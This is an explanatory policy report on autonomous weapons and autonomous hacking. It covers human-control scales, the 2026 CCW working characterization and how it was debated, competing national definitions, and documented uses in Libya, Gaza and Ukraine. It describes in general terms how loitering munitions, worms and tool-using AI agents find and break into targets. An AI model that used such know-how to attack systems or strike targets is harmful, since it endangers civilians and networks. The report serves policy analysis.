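# Autonomous weapons and autonomous hacking as questions for international policy

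## What are autonomous weapons and autonomous hacking, and why study them together?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Autonomous hacking means breaking into computer systems with software that chooses and carries out the steps with little or no human direction. States have discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Hacking as a matter of international security has been on the UN's agenda since 1998.

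The simplest autonomous weapons are old. A landmine explodes when it registers weight or contact, without anyone choosing the victim. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Newer systems worry governments more because they move and because their makers are widening the range of targets they can attack.

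### Which functions the machine takes over

Autonomy is easier to describe function by function than as a property of a whole weapon. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) define it broadly as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They borrow a list of five weapon functions that can be autonomous: movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems, and monitoring of the weapon's own condition. A drone that flies a programmed route by itself is autonomous in movement but perhaps in no other function.

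The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it selects a target and applies force to it by itself, with or without artificial intelligence. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or stays locked on a target that a person picked, does not qualify. Autonomous weapons usually rely on a target profile, a stored pattern such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, which software compares with what the sensors pick up. The user therefore knows what kind of target the weapon will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

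Specialists describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale, drawn from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that also applies fairly well to hacking.

| Position of the person | Weapon | Equivalent in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person weighs a specific target, often by looking at it, before starting the attack | A person studies a specific system and starts each step |
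| In the loop | A person picks from a list of targets that the system has generated | A person picks from a list of flaws that the software has found |
| On the loop | A person approves an attack on a target that the system has identified | A person approves a break-in that the software proposes |
| On the loop | The system selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto | The software goes ahead unless a person stops it in time |
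| Out of the loop | The system selects targets from programmed profiles and attacks with no direct human involvement | The software chooses its own way in and onward, and a person learns of it afterwards |

People use these labels loosely. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a "human in the loop", meaning that an operator authorises strikes on targets the system has designated. On Sharkey's scale, that operator is "on the loop". The label means little unless we also know what the operator can see and how long they have to decide. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting may already have made some human control more nominal than real.

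### A loitering munition from launch to strike

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target with its sensors and destroys it by flying into it and exploding. A crew launches it towards a set of coordinates, and it flies there by itself and starts to circle. Software searches its camera or radar data for signatures it can recognise, such as the outline of a tank. According to manufacturers, the operator of a typical model monitors it from a ground station over a two-way datalink, authorises the strike, and can still call off the dive if the situation changes.

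The War Zone's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* describes much the same sequence for a drone from the American company Anduril. Once the soldier has a target, the soldier chooses where the drone will wait, usually too far away for anyone near the target to see or hear it. The drone stays there and tracks the target until the soldier orders the strike.

Removing the need for an operator's approval hardly changes the aircraft itself. Analysts often class the Israeli Harpy, built to attack air defences, as an autonomous weapon because it can select and strike a target after launch without further human action. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any force has fielded it in that mode. The status of the Turkish Kargu-2 is even less clear. According to a 2023 article on the ICRC's law blog, its maker, STM, once advertised it as having both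 autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it without supervision, STM insisted that the same aircraft's operator performs the whole mission.

### An intrusion from the first flaw onward

Suppose someone gives a program an aim, such as reaching a particular company's records. The program finds out which of the company's machines it can reach from outside and what software they run. It searches that software for a vulnerability, a flaw that an intruder can use, and then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The first machine it gets into is usually unimportant, so it finds out what else it can reach from there and repeats the search, moving from computer to computer until it arrives at the records, which it can copy, alter or lock. Such a program is autonomous to the extent that it chooses each step based on the results of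 the last, whereas a fixed script would stop at the first result its programmer had not planned for.

Engineers first automated the early steps of hacking. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard 2017), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes automatic exploit generation, in which software finds bugs and produces working exploits for them. It also describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The machines had to find and patch flaws within seconds, where people usually took months, and to find weaknesses in their opponents' systems before the opponents did. AI hacking has since advanced well beyond such contests.

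Defenders also use automation, such as network security software that recognises attacks and responds to them faster than anyone can follow. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, alleged that a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind might also strike back at the source of an attack automatically.

A rule requiring one human decision before the strike suits the munition, because its dive is a single, obvious moment. An intrusion has no such moment, since entry may do no damage and the harm may come weeks later, several machines away from the entry point. Anyone writing the same rule for hacking would first have to decide which step counts as the strike.

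### The rules of war and the forum in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the body of law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up in almost every argument about autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: the parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
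- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack that they can expect to cause incidental civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, to minimise incidental harm and to call off an attack that proves unlawful.

Each of these requires a person to judge a particular case, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not yet know its details. The ICRC concludes that this person must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make in the area and period in which it is active.

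States have debated autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes the convention's purpose as banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, while its five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions on specific weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Any party may propose a new protocol. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the convention has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017.

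The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. In 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations held three sessions on options ranging from a binding treaty to no new measures, and could not agree on how to reflect their own discussions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* argues that states have used consensus as a veto for years, and calls for moving the subject to a forum where a few heavily armed countries cannot block it. The rule does have an advantage, because a text that passes has the support of the main military powers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without them.

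### How the early research agendas put the questions

UNIDIR began a project on autonomy in weapons in 2013. At the time, some people wanted to ban "killer robots", others wanted a moratorium on their development, and a third camp preferred national self-regulation or waiting to see what happened. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* observed that many governments were still trying to understand the issues before choosing among these positions.

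Two years later, the AI researchers Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out a broader agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The article drew on a conference held that year and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its entry on autonomous weapons consists almost entirely of questions. Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law? If states want to ban them, can they define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban? If states permit them, how should the weapons fit into the chain of command so that responsibility stays with specific people? Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also asked whether the weapons would make governments less reluctant to fight, start "accidental" battles or wars, or become the favoured tool of oppressors and terrorists. Governments still argue about most of these questions more than ten years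 later.

The same article discusses weapons under law and ethics, but cyberattacks under computer science, as a security problem. Russell and colleagues thought attackers would probably use AI, and recommended research on detecting intrusions, analysing malicious software and examining code for potential exploits. The last of these helps attackers as well as defenders. Their discussion of "meaningful human control", a phrase some diplomats already used, was mainly about vehicles and weapons, and they did not ask who should approve a hack.

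In a 2017 paper, Vignard compared the two subjects and found that human control was a leading theme of the diplomatic talks on weapons but had been absent from the UN's expert groups on cyber security.

### Where the two problems meet and where they part

The most obvious similarity between autonomous weapons and autonomous hacking is speed. Vignard gives the example of two online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for under 40 dollars cost more than 23 million. Neither program had malfunctioned. Weapons or cyber defences that respond to one another could escalate in a similar way before anyone intervened. Vignard calls this a "flash conflict", after stock market flash crashes. The bookselling case shows that such loops occur, but not how likely they are between armed forces, which have strong reasons to build in ways to stop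 them.

With both technologies, a person sets the aim and software decides the details, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the result. States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have affirmed that people and governments remain responsible under international law at all times. This principle can be hard to apply, because the commander may have had no reason to foresee a particular strike and the programmer may never have heard of the operation. In hacking cases, investigators must first find out who sent the software.

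The two subjects also overlap because autonomous weapons depend on code, which can be hacked. After a review in 2014, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded that nearly all the US weapon systems tested had significant cyber vulnerabilities. A munition that circles for hours out of contact gives an adversary time to tamper with it, and its operators may have no way to notice. If a whole class of weapons shares the same software, a flaw in that software affects all of them.

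The first difference is that a munition is a physical object, which a factory has to build and an inspector can at least count. Code can be copied across the world in seconds at almost no cost. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed, and it ended up in the WannaCry ransomware. EternalBlue did its best-known damage after the leak, on machines whose owners had not patched the flaw. This suggests that an exploit can remain useful after disclosure, although Vignard maintains that exploits for unknown flaws are worthless once someone discloses or uses them, which would make them far more perishable than missiles.

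A strike is also hard to miss, while an intrusion can go unnoticed, as can the flaw that allows it. The Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. The difference is smaller when it comes to detecting autonomy, because wreckage shows that a munition struck but seldom shows whether an operator approved its dive.

Lastly, the UN has kept the subjects apart. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on weapons is open to all parties, other states and non-governmental organisations. The cyber groups, which were also called Groups of Governmental Experts, met in private between 2004 and 2017, with 15 to 25 member states and no observers. Different sections of foreign ministries followed the two sets of talks and had almost no contact with each other.

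Vignard advised against merging the talks, arguing that hacking, unlike physical weapons, calls into question the meaning of basic terms in the UN Charter such as "territory" and "armed attack". That is sensible advice for negotiators, because consensus is hard to reach on even one of the subjects. But Vignard also warned that whatever states say in the CCW about human control could set expectations for cyber operations, which is a strong reason to study the two together. For example, a rule on human control that covered only physical weapons would not have applied to Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant by making them spin out of control.

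## Which weapons and which cyber tools count as autonomous?

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines whether an international rule would cover a program like Stuxnet or a drone that steers itself for the last few seconds of its flight. Governments have come closest to agreeing on a definition in paragraph 25 of the report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted overnight on 4–5 September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text. Delegates call the paragraph a "working characterization" because it identifies the systems they are discussing and leaves a legal definition for later. Governments have no comparable text for hacking tools.

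### The working characterization, phrase by phrase

Much of the wording goes back to a draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In that draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. It "can identify, select, and engage a target", and it can do all three "without intervention" by the person operating it. Three notes follow:

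- Note A: a system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets.
- Note B: a system still counts if people can also use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.
- Note C: the group may later change the description or exclude certain types of system.

"Combination" means that the weapon and the autonomy don't have to be in the same machine. A drone that finds a tank, a computer elsewhere that chooses it as the target and a launcher that fires could together form one autonomous weapon system. Mexico made this point at the group's last session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Several delegations found "functionally integrated" unclear, so the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed "operate together" instead.

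Australia did not want the term "autonomous weapon" to cover software that only supplies information. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) makes the same distinction. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, whereas the Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, labels objects in images for analysts, and a person has to act on the label before anyone fires.

"Without intervention" refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Someone still has to switch the system on. A weapon can still count as autonomous if a supervisor could veto an attack, provided it can attack without waiting for that person's approval.

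The word "can" is important, and paragraph 25 uses "is capable of" in its place. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair read out an understanding of it for the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "is capable of" applies to everything after it. A system belongs in the category because of what it is able to do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

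Under the chair's reading, a navy cannot exclude a gun from the category by saying it bought the gun to shoot down missiles. This reading also makes the category large, because a munition with an autonomous mode qualifies even if its owner never switches that mode on. The Harpy would therefore qualify, although Bode and Watts found it unclear whether any force had fielded it in its autonomous mode.

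No delegation challenged the chair's reading in that meeting, but the reading is a comment on the paragraph and not part of its text. Türkiye put on record that it regards the characterization as purely descriptive. Designers decide what a weapon can do, yet the final report no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which criticises Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

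### Why states fought over "identify"

Sari traces how the group kept changing which verbs to use. A 2019 report referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair shortened this to "select and engage", reasoning that nobody can select a target without identifying it. The December 2025 draft restored "identify".

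If "and" joins the verbs, a weapon must do all of the tasks by itself to count, so each extra verb gives a government another way to claim that its weapon does not. It could argue, for example, that its engineers wrote the target profile and that people therefore did the identifying. Note A is meant to block that argument. Some observers doubted that it would, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), a report from a January meeting. Other delegations worried that the draft might now be too broad, covering homing missiles that armed forces have used for years.

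Delegates also meant different things by "identify". Sari finds at least five senses in the group's records, which are easiest to see in a munition that hunts radars. The munition "identifies" something when its receiver picks up a signal against the background noise, and again when it matches the signal to a stored library of hostile radars. The staff who compiled the library had already identified the kind of target they wanted. If they sent the munition after one particular radar, identifying could mean confirming that it had found that radar. To a lawyer, it could mean judging that the radar is a military objective.

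The matching sense now dominates, although the group dropped a proposed definition along those lines. Sari concludes that people and machines always share both identification and selection, so a definition should depend on how they divide the work. This approach is more useful than arguing about "and" and "or", because it draws attention to how much a commander decides to settle before launch.

### A particular convoy or any tank

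In 2026 the group added a sentence to note A that excludes a system from the characterization when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A missile that a crew fires at a ship they have chosen is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself, but a missile they send to look for any enemy warship is one.

The phrase "group of targets" left a loophole because a government could call all the enemy's tanks a group. The chair proposed "specific group of targets" and explained on 4 September that the personnel must have determined the grouping themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. The exemption does not apply if they specify only a category or class and the system selects which members to attack.

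Norway gave the clearest examples, in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. It counted a vehicle with a known licence plate as a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" as a specific group. Being an enemy vehicle is not enough to belong to a specific group. Norway also thought that three combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not form a specific group, even if the operator had picked out each of them. This is odd, because a person would have made every choice that the sentence is supposed to require.

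Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would have required a person to choose every member. The chair refused, saying the word "group" would then add nothing. So a munition can itself select which tank in a convoy to hit and still fall outside the characterization.

Brazil and Ireland raised a different concern, that a person's choice of target can become outdated before the weapon strikes. A commander may choose a building full of soldiers, and the weapon may arrive after they have left and a family has moved in. To address this, the chair suggested that personnel should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can set in advance the exact time at which a torpedo will hit a moving ship. China feared that the phrase would cover mines and other weapons that their victims set off. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement", which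 several delegations preferred. The understanding that the chair later read out covers only who chooses the target, not the timing.

The exemption also means that a munition's classification can change with how its crew assigns targets, even though what it "is capable of" stays the same. The same munition can fall inside the characterization when the crew sends it to find any radar in a valley and outside it when they send it after one radar they have already found.

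### How lethal is "lethal"?

The word "lethal" is in the group's name and mandate, but the law of war does not limit its rules to lethal weapons. It protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their homes. A draft of May 2025 defined "lethal" as able to kill a person, but the chair removed the definition that September because he thought it unnecessary. The December draft kept "lethal" in the name of the weapons and included note B to prevent the word from excluding too much.

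South Korea reopened the question in the last week of talks by asking for the words "with lethal force" after "engage a target". Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon caused a civilian to lose a limb. The chair replied that he needed the phrase to get consensus and that note B protected Panama's position. Australia read the phrase to mean that the weapon must be capable of lethal force, but that a particular use of it need not kill anyone.

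On that reading, the phrase makes little difference to missiles and armed drones, since almost anything that can wreck a vehicle can also kill a person, but it matters for weapons that use no physical force. Belgium warned that adding the phrase could exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones, and was willing to accept a Swiss compromise, "with force". The chair's understanding of 4 September may reduce this effect, because he applied "is capable of" to the manner of engagement too.

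### What the United States, the ICRC and China leave out

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what it is intended to do, a missile arguably fits both if it could attack the wrong ship but was never meant to. The air force article *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* cites a related objection by the scholar Heather Roff that "select" and "engage" are themselves open to interpretation.

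The directive's scope clause, which Scharre (2023) reproduces with commentary, covers both lethal and non-lethal force, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms or autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not govern an autonomous hacking tool built by the Pentagon.

The ICRC's definition is broader than the American one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (Peys, 2025) gives a definition similar to the ICRC's, in which the weapon itself starts the strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. A pressure plate triggered by a preset weight is enough, so mines count. But the ICRC's definition requires the use of force, so it is unclear whether it covers software that disables a computer without breaking it.

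The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the narrower July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urges states not to reduce its scope.

China would exclude most of what the others include. In August 2026 it proposed limiting the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate argued that a device for lighting up or marking a battlefield should not count as a lethal weapon just because it might hit and kill someone by accident. The chair responded with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot at aircraft but which soldiers found extremely effective against tanks.

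An earlier Chinese paper, from 2018, defined LAWS even more narrowly. It listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. No army would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban on weapons defined this way and give up almost nothing.

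Britain, like China, has thought of autonomy as something close to independent reasoning. In 2011 its defence ministry described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Such definitions direct attention to machines that may never exist, while much simpler machines already find and attack targets.

### Where cyber tools fall

The working characterization could cover a hacking tool only if the tool is a weapon. Sari points out that the main treaties on armed conflict do not define "weapon" in general, but national manuals agree that it is something designed or intended to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Australia's definition includes "intangible" devices and the "neutralisation" of objects. Stuxnet would easily qualify under that wording because it wrecked centrifuges, but a program that copies a ministry's emails would not. The US Air Force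 avoided deciding whether cyber tools are weapons in the title of its 2011 instruction on legal reviews, which lists "weapons" and "cyber capabilities" separately.

It would also have to fit the convention. The December draft opened with a phrase limiting the characterization to the scope of the CCW, in brackets because states had not agreed on it. When the chair presented the final report a week after its adoption, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described the characterization as one "within the framework of the CCW". The CCW covers conventional weapons, a term it does not define but which normally means weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. It also applies only in armed conflicts, whereas most hacking takes place in peacetime.

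Belgium's worry about the words "with lethal force" suggests that it thought a cyber weapon might otherwise be covered. Sari, by contrast, treats physical force as part of what makes something an autonomous weapon. On balance, the characterization probably excludes nearly all hacking tools. The possible exceptions are programs that cause physical destruction during a war, and a government would have good arguments for excluding even those.

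### A worm and an AI agent

Even if everyone agreed that code could be a weapon, they would still need to decide which code is autonomous. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The WannaCry worm searched for machines with one flaw, got in with the EternalBlue exploit, locked the files and began searching again from there. No person chose the victims, but the program had only one way in. If a machine's owner had patched the flaw, WannaCry could only try the next machine.

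An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line, and a goal that someone has given it. The model makes a plan, runs a command, reads the result and revises the plan. If the first flaw it tries has been patched, it can look for a password left in a file or an unreported flaw in the software. It may take a route through a network that neither its developer nor its user had thought of.

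The definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who chose the target. By that test, WannaCry was more autonomous than an AI agent that a user sends into one company's network, because the user has named the victim. If the test is who chose the method, the agent is more autonomous. Stuxnet falls somewhere between the two. It spread by fixed rules, but it carried something like a target profile, since it looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and did damage only where it found one.

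A definition for hacking would need to cover both choices. The worm shows that software can do great harm without any judgement about its victims, and the agent shows that a user who names the target may still know little about the operation. The definition would also need to specify what counts as a target, because an agent on its way to one company's records may break into a supplier's computer that no person had selected. Weapons seldom raise this question, because a missile does not attack what it passes on the way to its target.

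### Five systems compared

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The loitering munition, like the Harpy, is sent to find any hostile radar in an area. A pilot picks the drone's target vehicle, and the drone's computer holds the course if jamming cuts the link. The hacking agent is told to disable any enemy air-defence computers it can reach.

| System | Paragraph 25, as the chair reads it | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | China's 2026 proposal |
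|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Disputed | Outside its scope | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Covered | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Loitering munition hunting radars | Covered | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Drone that steers itself in the last seconds | Not covered | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| Hacking agent | Probably not covered | Outside its scope | Unclear | Not covered |

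Mines cause the most disagreement. Sari holds that they react to whatever sets them off without choosing between targets, and many delegations regard them as outside the characterization. The United States told the group that it did not need to focus on landmines because a CCW protocol already regulates them, but that protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines. Some naval mines also compare a passing ship's noise and magnetic field with stored signatures before exploding, which is close to what the group means by identifying a target.

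The best-known close-in gun is the American Phalanx, in service since 1980, which can search for, track and shoot down incoming missiles without an operator's input. Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets but does not select them by its own reasoning. That distinction is hard to maintain under the chair's reading, because the gun picks individual targets from a class set by the crew. Czechia asked the group to avoid wording that would automatically cover defences like this. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older automatic weapons have caused less concern because they stay in one place, have users nearby and look for simple targets. The characterization does not account for any of these differences, so any lighter treatment for defensive guns would have to come from the rules that follow it.

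Because a person chose the target vehicle, the drone does not count as autonomous, but different settings could change that even with the same airframe and explosive. Sari notes that a homing weapon moves towards the autonomous category once its users let the seeker pick any target of a given class within a search area.

The hacking agent fits the three verbs at least as well as the munition does. It finds computers, works out which of them belong to the air defences and disables them, without a person approving each target. The rest of the wording, about weapons, force and the scope of the convention, excludes it.

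## How far are autonomous weapons already in use?

Automatic guns have defended warships for decades, and several armies now use software that proposes targets for people to approve. There is much less evidence of weapons choosing and attacking targets on their own. The two best-known cases are one in Libya in 2020, which a UN panel described in a few sentences, and one in Ukraine in July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three people.

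### Air defences that fire by themselves

Armed forces openly describe the automatic mode of their air defences, so nobody disputes that such systems exist. A gun like the Phalanx has the narrow job of targeting small, fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water. A crew that stopped to consider each missile would often respond too late.

Some of the mistakes are also well documented. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Human approval was a weak safeguard because the crew had little information beyond what the machine gave them. Investigators could reconstruct the event because the missile and the aircraft belonged to allies, but they have had much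 less evidence to work from in Libya and Ukraine.

### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software searches intelligence, such as intercepted calls and aerial images, for people or places that might be military targets. Like Project Maven, it is not an autonomous weapon, but critics worry that the people who approve its suggestions may barely check them.

The most detailed public accounts concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army has described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call about another system, Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the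 system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful.

In both accounts a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on what the approval involved. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army holds the records that could settle the matter, such as those showing how long each review took.

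By March 2026 similar concerns had arisen about AI-assisted weapons in the war in Iran and the Gulf. Most of these weapons are "semi-autonomous", which implies that a person still approves the attack. As in Gaza, though, outsiders cannot tell how carefully that person does so.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The claim that a drone hunted people by itself in Libya comes from two paragraphs in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and the paragraphs explain how Turkish equipment helped the government in Tripoli drive back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring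 data connectivity" with their operators.

The panel found that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, and dated that finding to 27 May 2020. But it did not describe a particular attack by a Kargu-2, with a place, a date or a victim. The sentence about the convoys doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked any of them, because it uses the word "or". The statement about programming is also ambiguous, because a drone that needs no data link might find its own target or might continue towards one its operator has already picked.

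The sourcing is also thin. The panel supports its whole account of how the fighting changed with one footnote, which lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

Some of the coverage misread the panel's report. The panel wrote that "these suffered significant casualties", referring to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. A news article reproduced in an ICRC casebook applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole, which made it sound as if soldiers had died. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out at the time that the panel had not established that anyone died.

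The Libyan case is good evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode reached a war zone, but poor evidence that it killed anyone in that mode. The panel also listed an Israeli-made Harpy, identified in April 2020, as an embargo breach, but did not name a supplier. The Harpy's ability to pick out radars by itself is much better documented than the panel's claims about the Kargu-2.

### Ukraine's drones and the last few hundred metres

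In Ukraine, both armies use AI mainly to steer drones through the end of an attack. The most detailed figures, mostly from 2024, are in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. The comparison below is between small drones that a pilot steers all the way and drones with autonomous navigation.

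| | Pilot steers throughout | With autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones needed per target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Training | Extensive flight hours | 30 minutes to a day |

The first two rows are consistent, since a crew needs an average of ten drones per success if one attack in ten succeeds, and between one and two if three in four succeed. But the figures come from people who build or use the drones, not from controlled trials, and a success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

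AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely.

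*Ukranian Drones* describes a 2025 strike that shows how the typical system works. A Ukrainian crew had chosen a building that Russian soldiers were using, and piloted drones had already missed it. The pilot of a drone called the Bumblebee flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. It lost its signal on the way down, corrected its own heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside. Because the crew had picked the building, the Bumblebee would not count as an autonomous weapon under the CCW group's working characterization, even though nobody could have called it back.

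Ukrainian officials said the drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged around the same time that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

Use has grown since then. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a January New York Times report, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. AI can now spot a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the pilot sees it, according to a remark quoted by Martyshchenko in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President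 Zelenskyy has warned AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Headlines often overstate what the machines do. In the test covered by Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade used software that drove a ground robot but did not choose targets. The article calls this the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

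A remotely piloted drone depends on radio signals to get its position from navigation satellites and to exchange video and commands with its pilot. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with stronger noise on the same frequencies. Even without jamming, pilots of small attack drones often lose the video just before impact, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

A camera and a small computer can replace a drone's satellite navigation and its radio link to an operator. The software compares the ground below with stored images to work out where the drone is, then locks on to a target and steers towards it. This leaves no signal to jam, so the better the enemy's jamming becomes, the more an army gains by switching to autonomous drones. Russia and Ukraine both jam heavily, so both have this incentive.

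Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and form mesh networks, passing radio signals from one drone to the next. A pilot can then watch and steer a drone over a city far behind the front.

NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that jamming forced Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems during the attacks on Kyiv in early December 2026, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a military technology specialist who advises Zelenskyy. Beskrestnov is the main source for how the drones behaved. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites him as saying that two jamming "domes" over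 the city stop drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio control, but not autonomous ones.

*Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, relays an account of how drones behave when jammed. The standard program keeps the drone looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it is. Jamming that would make a drone harmless over open fields could therefore make it less predictable over a city. This behaviour depends on the program, which could have been written to make a jammed drone disarm itself or fly away.

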